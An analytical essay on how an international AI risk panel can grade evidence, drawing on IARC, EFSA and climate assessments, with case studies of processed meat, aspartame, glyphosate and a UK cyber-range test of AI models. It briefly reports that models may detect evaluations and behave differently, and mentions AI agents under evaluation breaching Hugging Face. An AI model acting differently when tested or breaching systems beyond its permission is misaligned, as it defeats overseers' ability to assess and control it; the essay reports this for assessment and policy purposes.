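# How an international AI risk panel can grade evidence, record dissent and state uncertainty: lessons from cancer, climate and chemical assessments

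## What assessment bodies do, and which ones now assess AI

An assessment body is a group of experts that judges existing research for governments but does not make policy. Its members usually run no experiments. They collect published studies on, say, a weedkiller or the Antarctic ice sheet, and report what those studies establish, how firmly, and where specialists disagree. Governments have used such bodies for cancer since the early 1970s and for climate since 1988. Since 2023 they have set up two for artificial intelligence (AI), where much of the evidence is thin or contested and nearly all of it goes out of date quickly.

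Governments separate the assessment of evidence from the choice of policy for practical reasons. Whether to ban a pesticide depends on whether it harms people, but also on what farmers would spray instead, who would pay, and how much risk the public will accept, and a toxicologist has no special authority on how much it should accept. If the same people decide both the science and the ban, anyone who dislikes the ban has a reason to distrust the science. A separate finding on harm is useful to governments whether or not they ban the product. Drawing on climate change, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly argued that countries with different interests need a shared, science-based understanding of AI before they can act together.

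The separation between science and politics is never complete, because someone has to choose the question, and governments will ignore answers to questions they did not have. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations (UN) for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the arrangement a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and Oweke says a body that fails to balance the two loses its authority.

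### Hazard, risk, confidence and likelihood

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. Risk is how likely and how bad the harm is, given actual exposure or use. An icy front step is a hazard, and its risk depends on who crosses it and how often. Ice on the step of an empty holiday cottage poses almost none of the risk that the same ice would pose at a busy doctor's surgery.

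Suppose the owner wants to know whether ice of this sort breaks bones. The owner could use hospital records of winter falls, laboratory tests that drag shoe soles across ice, and the physics of the thin wet layer that makes ice slippery. Each is an evidence stream, a kind of evidence that assessors judge on its own before they combine it with others. The physics is also mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a cause would produce the harm. For a chemical, the usual streams are studies of people, studies of animals and mechanistic work.

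Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a stated outcome is or will be true, such as a one-in-200 chance that a given visitor slips on a step this morning. Confidence is a body's judgement of how well founded a finding is, based on the evidence and on agreement among experts. An assessor with records from thousands of similar steps could have high confidence in the one-in-200 figure, even though a slip is improbable. A neighbour who has watched one person stumble and puts the chance at 60% is giving a high likelihood based on very little evidence.

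### Four older bodies

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, assesses whether agents such as chemicals, types of radiation and kinds of work can cause cancer in people. Its working groups sort each agent into one of four groups by the strength of the evidence and publish the results in the *IARC Monographs*.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses what published research shows about climate change, its effects and the possible responses. Volunteer scientists write its large assessment reports roughly every five to seven years, with special reports in between. Member governments approve the summaries line by line.

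The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) was founded in 2012 and does comparable work on nature. Governments ask it about the state of biodiversity and what people gain from it. It publishes global, regional and thematic assessments, including one on pollinators and one on invasive species.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gets narrower questions. The European Commission or a member state may ask it whether an additive is safe in the amounts people eat, or what dangers a pesticide poses in use. EFSA publishes a scientific opinion or conclusion, and the Commission and the member states then decide whether the product may be sold.

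An AI panel has to cover a field about as broad as the IPCC's. Governments will also want quick answers about particular products, which is closer to what they ask of EFSA.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two AI assessments began at a summit on AI safety that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The chair's statement from the summit, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the report to summarising the best existing research and identifying where more is needed, without making policy recommendations. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version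 came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

The UK government published the rules for that first report in February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). It described the guiding principles as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but power is distributed quite differently. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts and can ask for a remaining disagreement to go into a footnote or an appendix. Panel members cannot block a sentence, which a government can do in an IPCC summary.

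Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February 2026. A writing team of more than 30 people worked under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including several of the companies whose systems the report covers. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and has further staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

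Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for this edition. The 29 nations include China but not the United States, which took part at Bletchley.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 report covered, and concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It covers what general-purpose AI can do now and may do by 2030, what emerging risks it poses, and how well the available ways of managing them work. It includes evidence up to the end of November 2025. The team says it narrowed the scope partly because a new UN body has a much wider remit.

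### The UN's scientific panel

That body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly founded it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. In the same resolution, the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. The Panel must synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and present one summary report a year to the Dialogue. It may also write thematic briefs on single issues. Its mandate excludes military AI. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, UN officials neither direct the scientific work nor approve the findings.

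An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. The Assembly had acted by consensus in August, but UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from the UN's regional information centre, records that on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Panel nonetheless includes two Americans. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist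 and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The Panel then worked very fast, publishing its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety and governance. Its short account of how members wrote it mentions those meetings but no rules for review or approval. The report also usefully lists seven areas in which the members say they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity and how much AI helps private actors misuse biology and chemistry.

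The Panel has since published two thematic briefs. It announced the first on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and released it as an advance unedited version. This brief is about a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The second appeared in November and covers how countries can build AI capacity without training their own frontier models, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. The Panel's first full annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

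Two assessments now exist, with different sponsors and scopes, but they are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, members of the UN Panel, were also senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the *Preliminary Report* cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

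### The evidence dilemma

Both groups put the same problem near the centre of their work and give it the same name. The Safety Report argues that AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may therefore entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Panel cites the Safety Report and makes the same argument, but puts more emphasis on lateness. It says policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists "it might be too late". The Safety Report's wording seems the better guide for an assessment body because it names both risks. Members who think only about the danger of waiting will be tempted to overstate thin evidence.

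Older assessment bodies have faced much of this problem. Tumours can appear decades after an exposure, and IARC's working groups have often had to judge an agent before results from human studies were available. But an asbestos fibre is the same today as it was in 1960, so every new study adds to what is known about it, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has finished studying its effects. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length becomes three to eight times as great between one annual report and the next.

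The limits of testing are a problem as well as speed. Much of what anyone knows about a new model comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, usually under set conditions rather than in ordinary use. The Panel lists several ways these tests can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers during training, may score so close to full marks that the test no longer distinguishes between strong systems, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers also hold most of the results, so government experts mainly see what the companies choose to share. Bengio and colleagues speak of an "evaluation gap" because results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards.

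The Panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to harder tests in which systems carry out real tasks, methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release. These would all produce better evidence eventually, but they don't help a panel decide what to write this year with the evidence it has.

### The order of a panel's tasks

The method follows a rough order, and early mistakes carry forward, so careful wording at the end can't fix a confused question at the start. One of the Panel's own examples shows the sequence. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different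 institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers.

A panel that wanted to go further would first choose whether to ask if AI can displace young workers at all or how many it is displacing in a given country. It would decide which studies to admit, whether to include an AI company's own usage data, and who is fit to judge the evidence. It would weigh each evidence stream, such as payroll records or experiments on single tasks, and then combine them. Next it would rate how much certainty the evidence as a whole supports, and choose words and numbers to express its confidence in its findings and the likelihood of what they describe. It would need to treat mass unemployment separately, because that outcome is severe and past records offer little direct evidence about it. Members who disagreed would record their reasons beside the finding. Outside reviewers would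 read the draft, and someone with the authority would approve it. When new payroll figures came out, the panel would have to decide whether they changed the answer.

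## Deciding whether to assess hazard or risk

A panel assesses a hazard when it asks whether AI can displace young workers, and a risk when it asks how many of them it is displacing in a given country. Both questions draw on much of the same literature, but for the second the panel also needs to know how many employers in that country use AI and for what.

IARC chose to assess hazard. It places agents in Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans"), Group 2A ("probably" carcinogenic), Group 2B ("possibly" carcinogenic) or Group 3 (not classifiable), regardless of how much cancer they cause. As Schachtman (2026) points out in *IARC's Precautionary Science*, there can be strong evidence that an agent is a weak carcinogen. Schachtman is a hostile critic of the agency, but he describes its scheme accurately on this point. He also notes that IARC adopted formal classes only in 1987. Before then, working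 groups wrote their conclusions in prose, with whatever qualifications they thought necessary.

### Processed meat and tobacco in one group

In October 2015 an IARC working group assessed red meat and processed meat, which is meat preserved by methods such as curing or smoking. IARC's *Red Meat and Processed Meat* frames the question as one of "carcinogenic hazard" and counts more than 800 epidemiological studies, which compare disease between groups of people. The experts put processed meat in Group 1. In an interview published with the result (IARC, 2015), Kurt Straif, then head of the Monographs programme, explained that they relied primarily on strong evidence about colorectal cancer. They put red meat in Group 2A because the human evidence was weaker.

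The working group also partly addressed risk. According to a notice from UICC, an international federation of cancer organisations, the group concluded that each 50 g of processed meat eaten daily (roughly one hot dog) raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%.

That 18% is a relative increase, so the number of extra cases depends on how common the cancer already is. In rich countries, roughly 4 to 6 people in every 100 develop colorectal cancer during their lives. At 5 in 100, 50 of every 1,000 people would get it. An 18% increase raises that to 59, so if 1,000 people ate a hot dog every day for life, about nine more of them would get the cancer. The increase would be about seven people if the starting risk were 4%, and about eleven if it were 6%. These estimates are rough because the starting risk is a population average that already includes people who eat processed meat. For comparison,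 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 15 to 30 times that of a non-smoker, which is an increase of at least 1,400%.

The estimated deaths are just as far apart. IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* (2015) passed on these worldwide figures:

| Agent | IARC group | Estimated cancer deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | 1 | about 1 million |
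| Alcohol | 1 | 600,000 |
| Air pollution | 1 | more than 200,000 |
| Processed meat | 1 | about 34,000 |
| Red meat | 2A | 50,000, if it causes cancer at all |

Tobacco and processed meat are in the same group, but tobacco kills about thirty times as many people. Red meat, in the last row, is in a lower group than processed meat but has a higher estimated death toll, so readers can't use the groups to rank agents by harm.

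Many readers did use them that way. *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*, a study of the episode, collected press reports from around the announcement. The Telegraph wrote that processed meat "ranks alongside smoking as major cause of cancer" and called Group 1 the "highest ranking". The BBC said processed meat was now in the same category as plutonium, but added that "a bacon sandwich is not as bad as smoking." NBC correctly read the class as a statement about evidence. It said earlier reports on meat had been hedged, whereas IARC stated plainly that processed meat causes cancer.

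The Telegraph could have got this right. The 18% figure and the death estimates were public, and Straif said that the risk to an individual "remains small" but matters for public health because so many people eat processed meat. But the classification was the headline result, and the figures showing the size of the risk were in supporting material. "Same group as tobacco" is also much easier to remember than a relative risk per 50 g.

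### Aspartame

Eight years later the World Health Organization (WHO) tried publishing a hazard class and a safe dose together for aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. IARC's working group met in June 2023. A separate body, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), reviewed aspartame a few weeks later. JECFA sets acceptable daily intakes, the amounts people can consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

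Both results came out on 14 July 2023. IARC put aspartame in Group 2B, citing limited evidence of a link with liver cancer. JECFA left the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 mg for a 70 kg adult. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg, so that adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

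Anyone who reported the hazard class that day had the number of cans in the same press release, which was a clear improvement on 2015. But Reuters had already reported the coming IARC class on 29 June, from unnamed sources, so for two weeks the public had the hazard class alone. IARC and JECFA also disagreed about the hazard itself, although they read many of the same studies. JECFA considered the human evidence of a link with cancer "not convincing", while IARC thought it good enough for "possibly carcinogenic". The joint release probably reduced confusion about how much aspartame is safe to drink, but it may well have increased confusion about whether it causes cancer.

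### The dispute over hazard classes

Some toxicologists think that better presentation cannot fix a scheme that leaves out potency. Alan Boobis and nine colleagues argued in 2016 that classification by hazard alone had become "outmoded". They traced it to the 1970s idea that chemicals are either carcinogens or non-carcinogens. They objected that this kind of classification puts processed meat in the same category as sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, and said it leads to health scares, needless costs and the loss of useful products. They wanted assessments to consider hazard together with dose and people's actual exposure.

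Schachtman makes a harsher case. He is a lawyer whose own biography mentions making courtrooms "safer for companies", and his paper comes from the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-backed group that campaigns for free enterprise. He alleges that believers in precaution have captured IARC, but his criticism of hazard classes doesn't depend on that. He argues that regulators, courts and journalists predictably treat an IARC hazard as dangerous in all circumstances, and that IARC knows it. For example, he says that a listing under California's Proposition 65 leads to warning labels regardless of actual exposure. That is overstated, because the law exempts exposures too low to pose a significant risk, although businesses must show that theirs qualify.

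His point about what IARC cannot conclude is better supported. IARC once had a Group 4, for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but in decades it put only one chemical there, an ingredient of nylon. In 2019 it moved that chemical to Group 3 and abolished Group 4, so the most favourable classification an agent can now receive is "not classifiable". Even so, IARC does not call everything a carcinogen. By his own count, it has put 135 agents in Group 1, 95 in Group 2A, 323 in Group 2B and 500 in Group 3, so nearly half are in the group with no finding of hazard.

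The best-known defence came in 2015 from Neil Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists, including past members of IARC's working groups. They found the criticisms of the programme unconvincing and defended hazard identification as a necessary step before estimating risk. Nobody can sensibly calculate how many cancers a solvent causes before deciding that it can cause cancer. There is also good reason to judge the hazard separately from exposure and the cost of controls. Exposure varies from country to country and changes when a factory installs better ventilation, and the cost of controls is a matter for governments. If the people judging the hazard also have to consider these, they will tend to resolve doubts in favour of a widely used product.

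The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. In his foreword to Schachtman's paper, Richard Williams, a former economist at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists the steps of a risk assessment in order: identify the hazard, measure exposure, relate dose to response, characterise the risk and choose how to manage it. Pearce and colleagues would not dispute that order. The two sides disagree about whether a body should publish after the first step and leave the rest to others. The meat episode supports the critics' view of how the public reads a hazard class published on its own, but it is not evidence that IARC's experts were wrong to settle the hazard separately.

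### The UK cyber range result

An AI panel will face the same problem mostly in capability evaluations. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an unusually clear example, using a cyber range it had built called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional research company with three separate Windows domains, for office work, administration and research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way to break in. Each AI model started on a machine with network access but no account in the company, and had to recover the scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password.

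AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

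Zorz also lists important conditions. The models ran with their safeguards disabled. The range's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intrusions and responding to them. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most company networks today. The result may also be an underestimate, since AISI says that a bigger budget or human guidance could improve performance.

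This is much closer to a hazard finding than to a risk estimate. It establishes that the models can take over a fairly well secured network under some conditions. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, but that is a success rate on one range, not the chance that a hospital or bank will suffer a break-in. Twelve runs is a small sample even for that range, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve.

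The comparison with IARC is limited because IARC put processed meat in Group 1 on the basis of cancers in people who ate it in ordinary life. A test with the safeguards off and nobody defending is more like feeding rats a high dose of a chemical. It has the great advantage that it can reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt, but someone still has to make the case for what the result implies outside the laboratory.

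The press made much the same mistake as in 2015. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) said that ChatGPT had broken British security in five hours after experts had spent months building it. The public uses ChatGPT with safeguards, which were off in the test, and the security protected an imaginary company. Constantin's headline also gives the time as five hours, a third of the median, though the summary beneath it mentions that the safeguards were off.

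Evidence about risk has to come from elsewhere, and here it points to a somewhat different danger. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and it attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. These attacks needed nothing like the original research that the Astra models did on the range, so a panel that inferred the risk from the range result alone would have told governments to watch the wrong models.

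### Three designs for an AI panel

An AI panel could copy IARC and publish only hazard findings. It could then report a result like AISI's within weeks, without waiting for data on attacks, which victims often don't disclose. But general-purpose AI can contribute to very many harms under some conditions. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published by The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University mentions an MIT database that already lists 1,600 AI risks. Tests could probably show that most of these can cause harm, so a minister would not know which to address first.

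Hazard findings also depend heavily on how hard the test is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from the outside testing company Irregular, gives results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". The finding "can break into hardened systems" would be true of Astra on AISI's range and false on Irregular's hardest tasks, so a hazard finding for AI has to state the test conditions.

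A panel that published only risk estimates would answer the question governments usually have. EFSA does this for additives, where it can find out roughly how much of a food people eat. The equivalent data for AI are poor. Fournier-Tombs suggests that the UN Panel start with global assessments and later add national ones, made by observatories or reported by governments, because exposure differs so much between countries. She also writes that where there is little AI adoption, there is little AI risk. That seems right for job losses or biased hiring software, but it is wrong for cyberattacks, since a country that hardly uses AI can still be attacked by people who do, and its networks may be easier targets. The panel would need a separate measure of exposure for each kind of harm.

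Risk estimates also give no warning when one is most needed. In September, a panel of this kind would have had to report no observed rise in attacks just before the rise became visible, and many readers would have taken that as reassurance.

The third design is a paired statement, in which the panel gives the hazard and the risk side by side and says so when it cannot estimate the risk. OpenAI already does something similar. Its hazard threshold for cyber capability, "Critical", covers a model that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra meets this threshold "with the right tools and access", then gives the company's view of the safeguards. The format is good, but OpenAI is judging its own protections, and risk also depends on the number of capable attackers and the state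 of their targets.

For the range result, a panel's paired statement might read:

> GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, well-secured Windows network without human help when its safeguards are off and nobody is responding to the attack. We cannot yet estimate how often attackers will use it against real organisations. The test behind this finding did not examine the public version's safeguards. AI-assisted attacks have risen since September 2026, but the reported attacks use widely available tools to exploit known weaknesses.

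Paired statements seem the best of the three options for an AI panel, provided that it learns from the aspartame case. A single group should assess the hazard, so that the public does not get conflicting verdicts on it, and should finish before anyone considers exposure. This preserves the separate hazard assessment that Pearce and colleagues defended. The hazard and risk statements should then appear in the same paragraph of the summary, because many journalists will read nothing else. If the risk statement isn't ready, the panel should publish the hazard finding anyway and say which data are missing. Otherwise, any company that holds the usage figures could delay the hazard finding by withholding them.

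Each half also needs its own date, because the NCSC's picture of actual attacks changed within two months, whereas AISI's finding about what the Astra models can do will stay true of those models. The NCSC responded to the range result the day it came out. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that progress in frontier models changes the "risk calculus" for all organisations. An agency that advises on defence can reasonably move from a hazard to a warning that quickly. A scientific panel would first have to show how many organisations resemble the range and how well the safeguards hold.

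## Deciding whose evidence and whose judgement to admit

After settling its question, a body must decide which studies to consider and who may judge them. If it admits only published papers, anyone can check its work, but it excludes companies' confidential tests, which may be the largest on the subject. Barring everyone the industry has paid excludes some of the few specialists who know the product well. Expert groups that made these choices differently reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate.

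### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, which the American company Monsanto brought to market in the 1970s. In March 2015 an IARC working group put it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". The group found limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. It found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that injure cells.

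In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which advises on traces of pesticide in food, said in May 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached much the same conclusion that September.

The agencies disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The joint meeting and the EPA were mainly concerned with people who eat food from treated fields, while IARC considered any exposure, including that of workers who spray for hours from backpack tanks. IARC and the joint meeting could therefore both be right. EFSA's finding, like IARC's, was about hazard instead of risk, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, nevertheless treats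 IARC as almost alone in assessing hazard.

The groups also judged different products. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, notes that the glyphosate EFSA assessed was 95% to 98.3% pure. The products farmers spray contain 2% to 60% glyphosate, plus other ingredients that change how the body absorbs it. IARC gave heavy weight to tests of these products. EFSA replied that the other ingredients might explain the DNA damage in such tests. That is a reasonable answer from an agency that assesses the active ingredient and leaves the approval of each product to member states, but it doesn't address the risk to people who spray the products. According to EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA's classification on glyphosate weed killer*, the EPA began work on comparing the toxicity of whole products only in 2016, about 42 years after the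 first glyphosate product went on sale.

### Published and confidential studies

IARC reads studies that are publicly available. Regulators also read the tests that companies must submit to get a pesticide approved, and in 2015 many of these were confidential. Benbrook counted the tests for genotoxicity (damage to genetic material) that the EPA or IARC had cited, and sorted them by source:

| Material tested | Source of the tests | Tests | Positive |
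|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | Companies, for regulators | 52 | 1 (2%) |
| Glyphosate alone | Published literature | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Weedkiller products | Companies, for regulators | 43 | 0 |
| Weedkiller products | Published literature | 65 | 49 (75%) |

The companies and the academics were mostly running different tests, so the table does not prove that companies get the results they pay for, though some of the gap may well come from that. Of the 95 company tests, 51 were for mutations in bacteria, a standard requirement of regulators. Of the 29 tests for direct DNA damage from glyphosate alone, 27 came from the published literature. Journals also tend to prefer positive results. Benbrook, who has been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto, counts a test as positive if it produced a significant response at even one dose. A fairer comparison would match company and independent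 results on the same test.

In a 2019 document quoted on the website of Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, the EPA called its evaluation "more robust" than IARC's because IARC considers only published data. The EPA did consider company tests as well, but by Benbrook's count its analysis covered only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables, which weakens its argument.

IARC's rule excluded useful government research as well as company research. The Agricultural Health Study, run by US government scientists, follows more than 50,000 people who apply pesticides. Its newer results on glyphosate were still unpublished in 2015, so the working group could not use them. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the group and had worked on the study, knew of the results and had testified that they would have altered IARC's analysis. The results, published later in 2017, showed no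 overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

### Kidney tumours in mice

Even when both sides had the same animal study, they could disagree about the statistics. In a 1983 experiment for Monsanto, researchers fed male mice glyphosate at three doses and left a control group untreated. IARC could use the results because the EPA had made them public. Kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 untreated mice, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 mice at the low, middle and high doses.

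One way to analyse this is to compare the highest dose with no dose, 3 in 50 against 1 in 49. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would produce an excess at least that large about 32% of the time, so the comparison doesn't establish an effect. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. With no effect, chance would produce a trend that strong about 3.4% of the time, which is below the customary 5% threshold.

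IARC relied on trend tests, while EFSA gave more weight to pairwise comparisons and to how often untreated mice in other experiments had developed the same tumours. Trend tests are usually better at detecting a gradual effect, and kidney tumours are rare in mice, which makes three of them more suspicious. But the top dose was very high, nearly 5 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, and researchers examine each animal for many kinds of tumour. Twenty independent trend tests on a harmless substance should produce about one false positive at the 5% threshold. Both approaches are defensible, but a body should publish its choice before seeing the results, so that it isn't suspected of choosing the approach that gave the answer it wanted.

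### A ghostwritten review

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Court documents released in 2017 included a Monsanto email about a later paper. The sender suggested that the company write the paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", adding that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way. The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, as Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) recounts. By then other papers had cited it 614 times. Martin van den Berg, the editor who retracted it, said nobody had raised the matter with him until two researchers complained in the summer of 2025.

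The retraction notice objected to unacknowledged writing by Monsanto employees and to the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. It also listed possible undisclosed payments, according to excerpts posted by Nestle (2026). Bayer replied that the review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger defence in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. They say that the editor identified no scientific error, and that the review left out other companies' studies because Monsanto had no right to share them.

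Several of the 66 signatories work for industry or its consultants, and two have a more direct interest. Helmut Greim led a 2015 review of glyphosate that Taylor & Francis is now investigating after similar allegations, and Peter Boogaard edits the journal that published it. The investigation, reported in Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), also covers a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denies that the 2013 review was ghostwritten, and one of Greim's co-authors stands by the 2015 review.

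The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. It also does not undo the regulators' findings, because the retracted paper was a review and contained no new experiments. Borgert and colleagues report that EFSA looked into the ghostwriting claims in 2017 and decided they would not have changed its assessment. An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency's new assessment would not rely on the paper (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). Bodies that had examined the original experiments still had that evidence without the review, but they had to decide how far to trust those experiments, many of which companies had paid for.

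The European Union has since let outsiders check much of the evidence that only regulators could read in 2015. Since March 2021 EFSA has published the studies that companies submit with new applications, apart from details it accepts as confidential. Companies must also notify EFSA of a study before it starts, so they can't quietly drop one with an unfavourable result.

### Who may judge

IARC gives participants in its meetings different roles. Working group members, who must have no conflicts of interest, draft the text and decide the classification. Invited specialists have knowledge the group needs but also a conflict of interest, so they may answer questions but may not draft text on the cancer data or help decide the classification. Observers, who often come from companies, may follow the discussion and speak if the chair allows it. Monsanto had an observer at the glyphosate meeting.

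The invited specialist there was Christopher Portier, a statistician who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon afterwards he became a paid consultant to lawyers for people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer. IARC had kept him out of the decision, but its rules could not cover work he had not yet taken on. Alan Boobis, the critic of hazard classes, chaired the joint FAO/WHO meeting while holding an unpaid post at the International Life Sciences Institute, a research group that had taken money from Monsanto.

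The two men's ties don't make their science wrong, but they gave each side a reason to dismiss the other's experts. A body can reduce that problem by disclosing ties before it publishes its findings. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares how other bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public register. Journalists and rival scientists can look for omissions, which probably makes experts more careful about what they leave out, but some experts with nothing to hide would rather not publish their finances. The agency also keeps people with current financial interests in drug companies off its committees, which excludes doctors who know a new drug best because they helped to test it.

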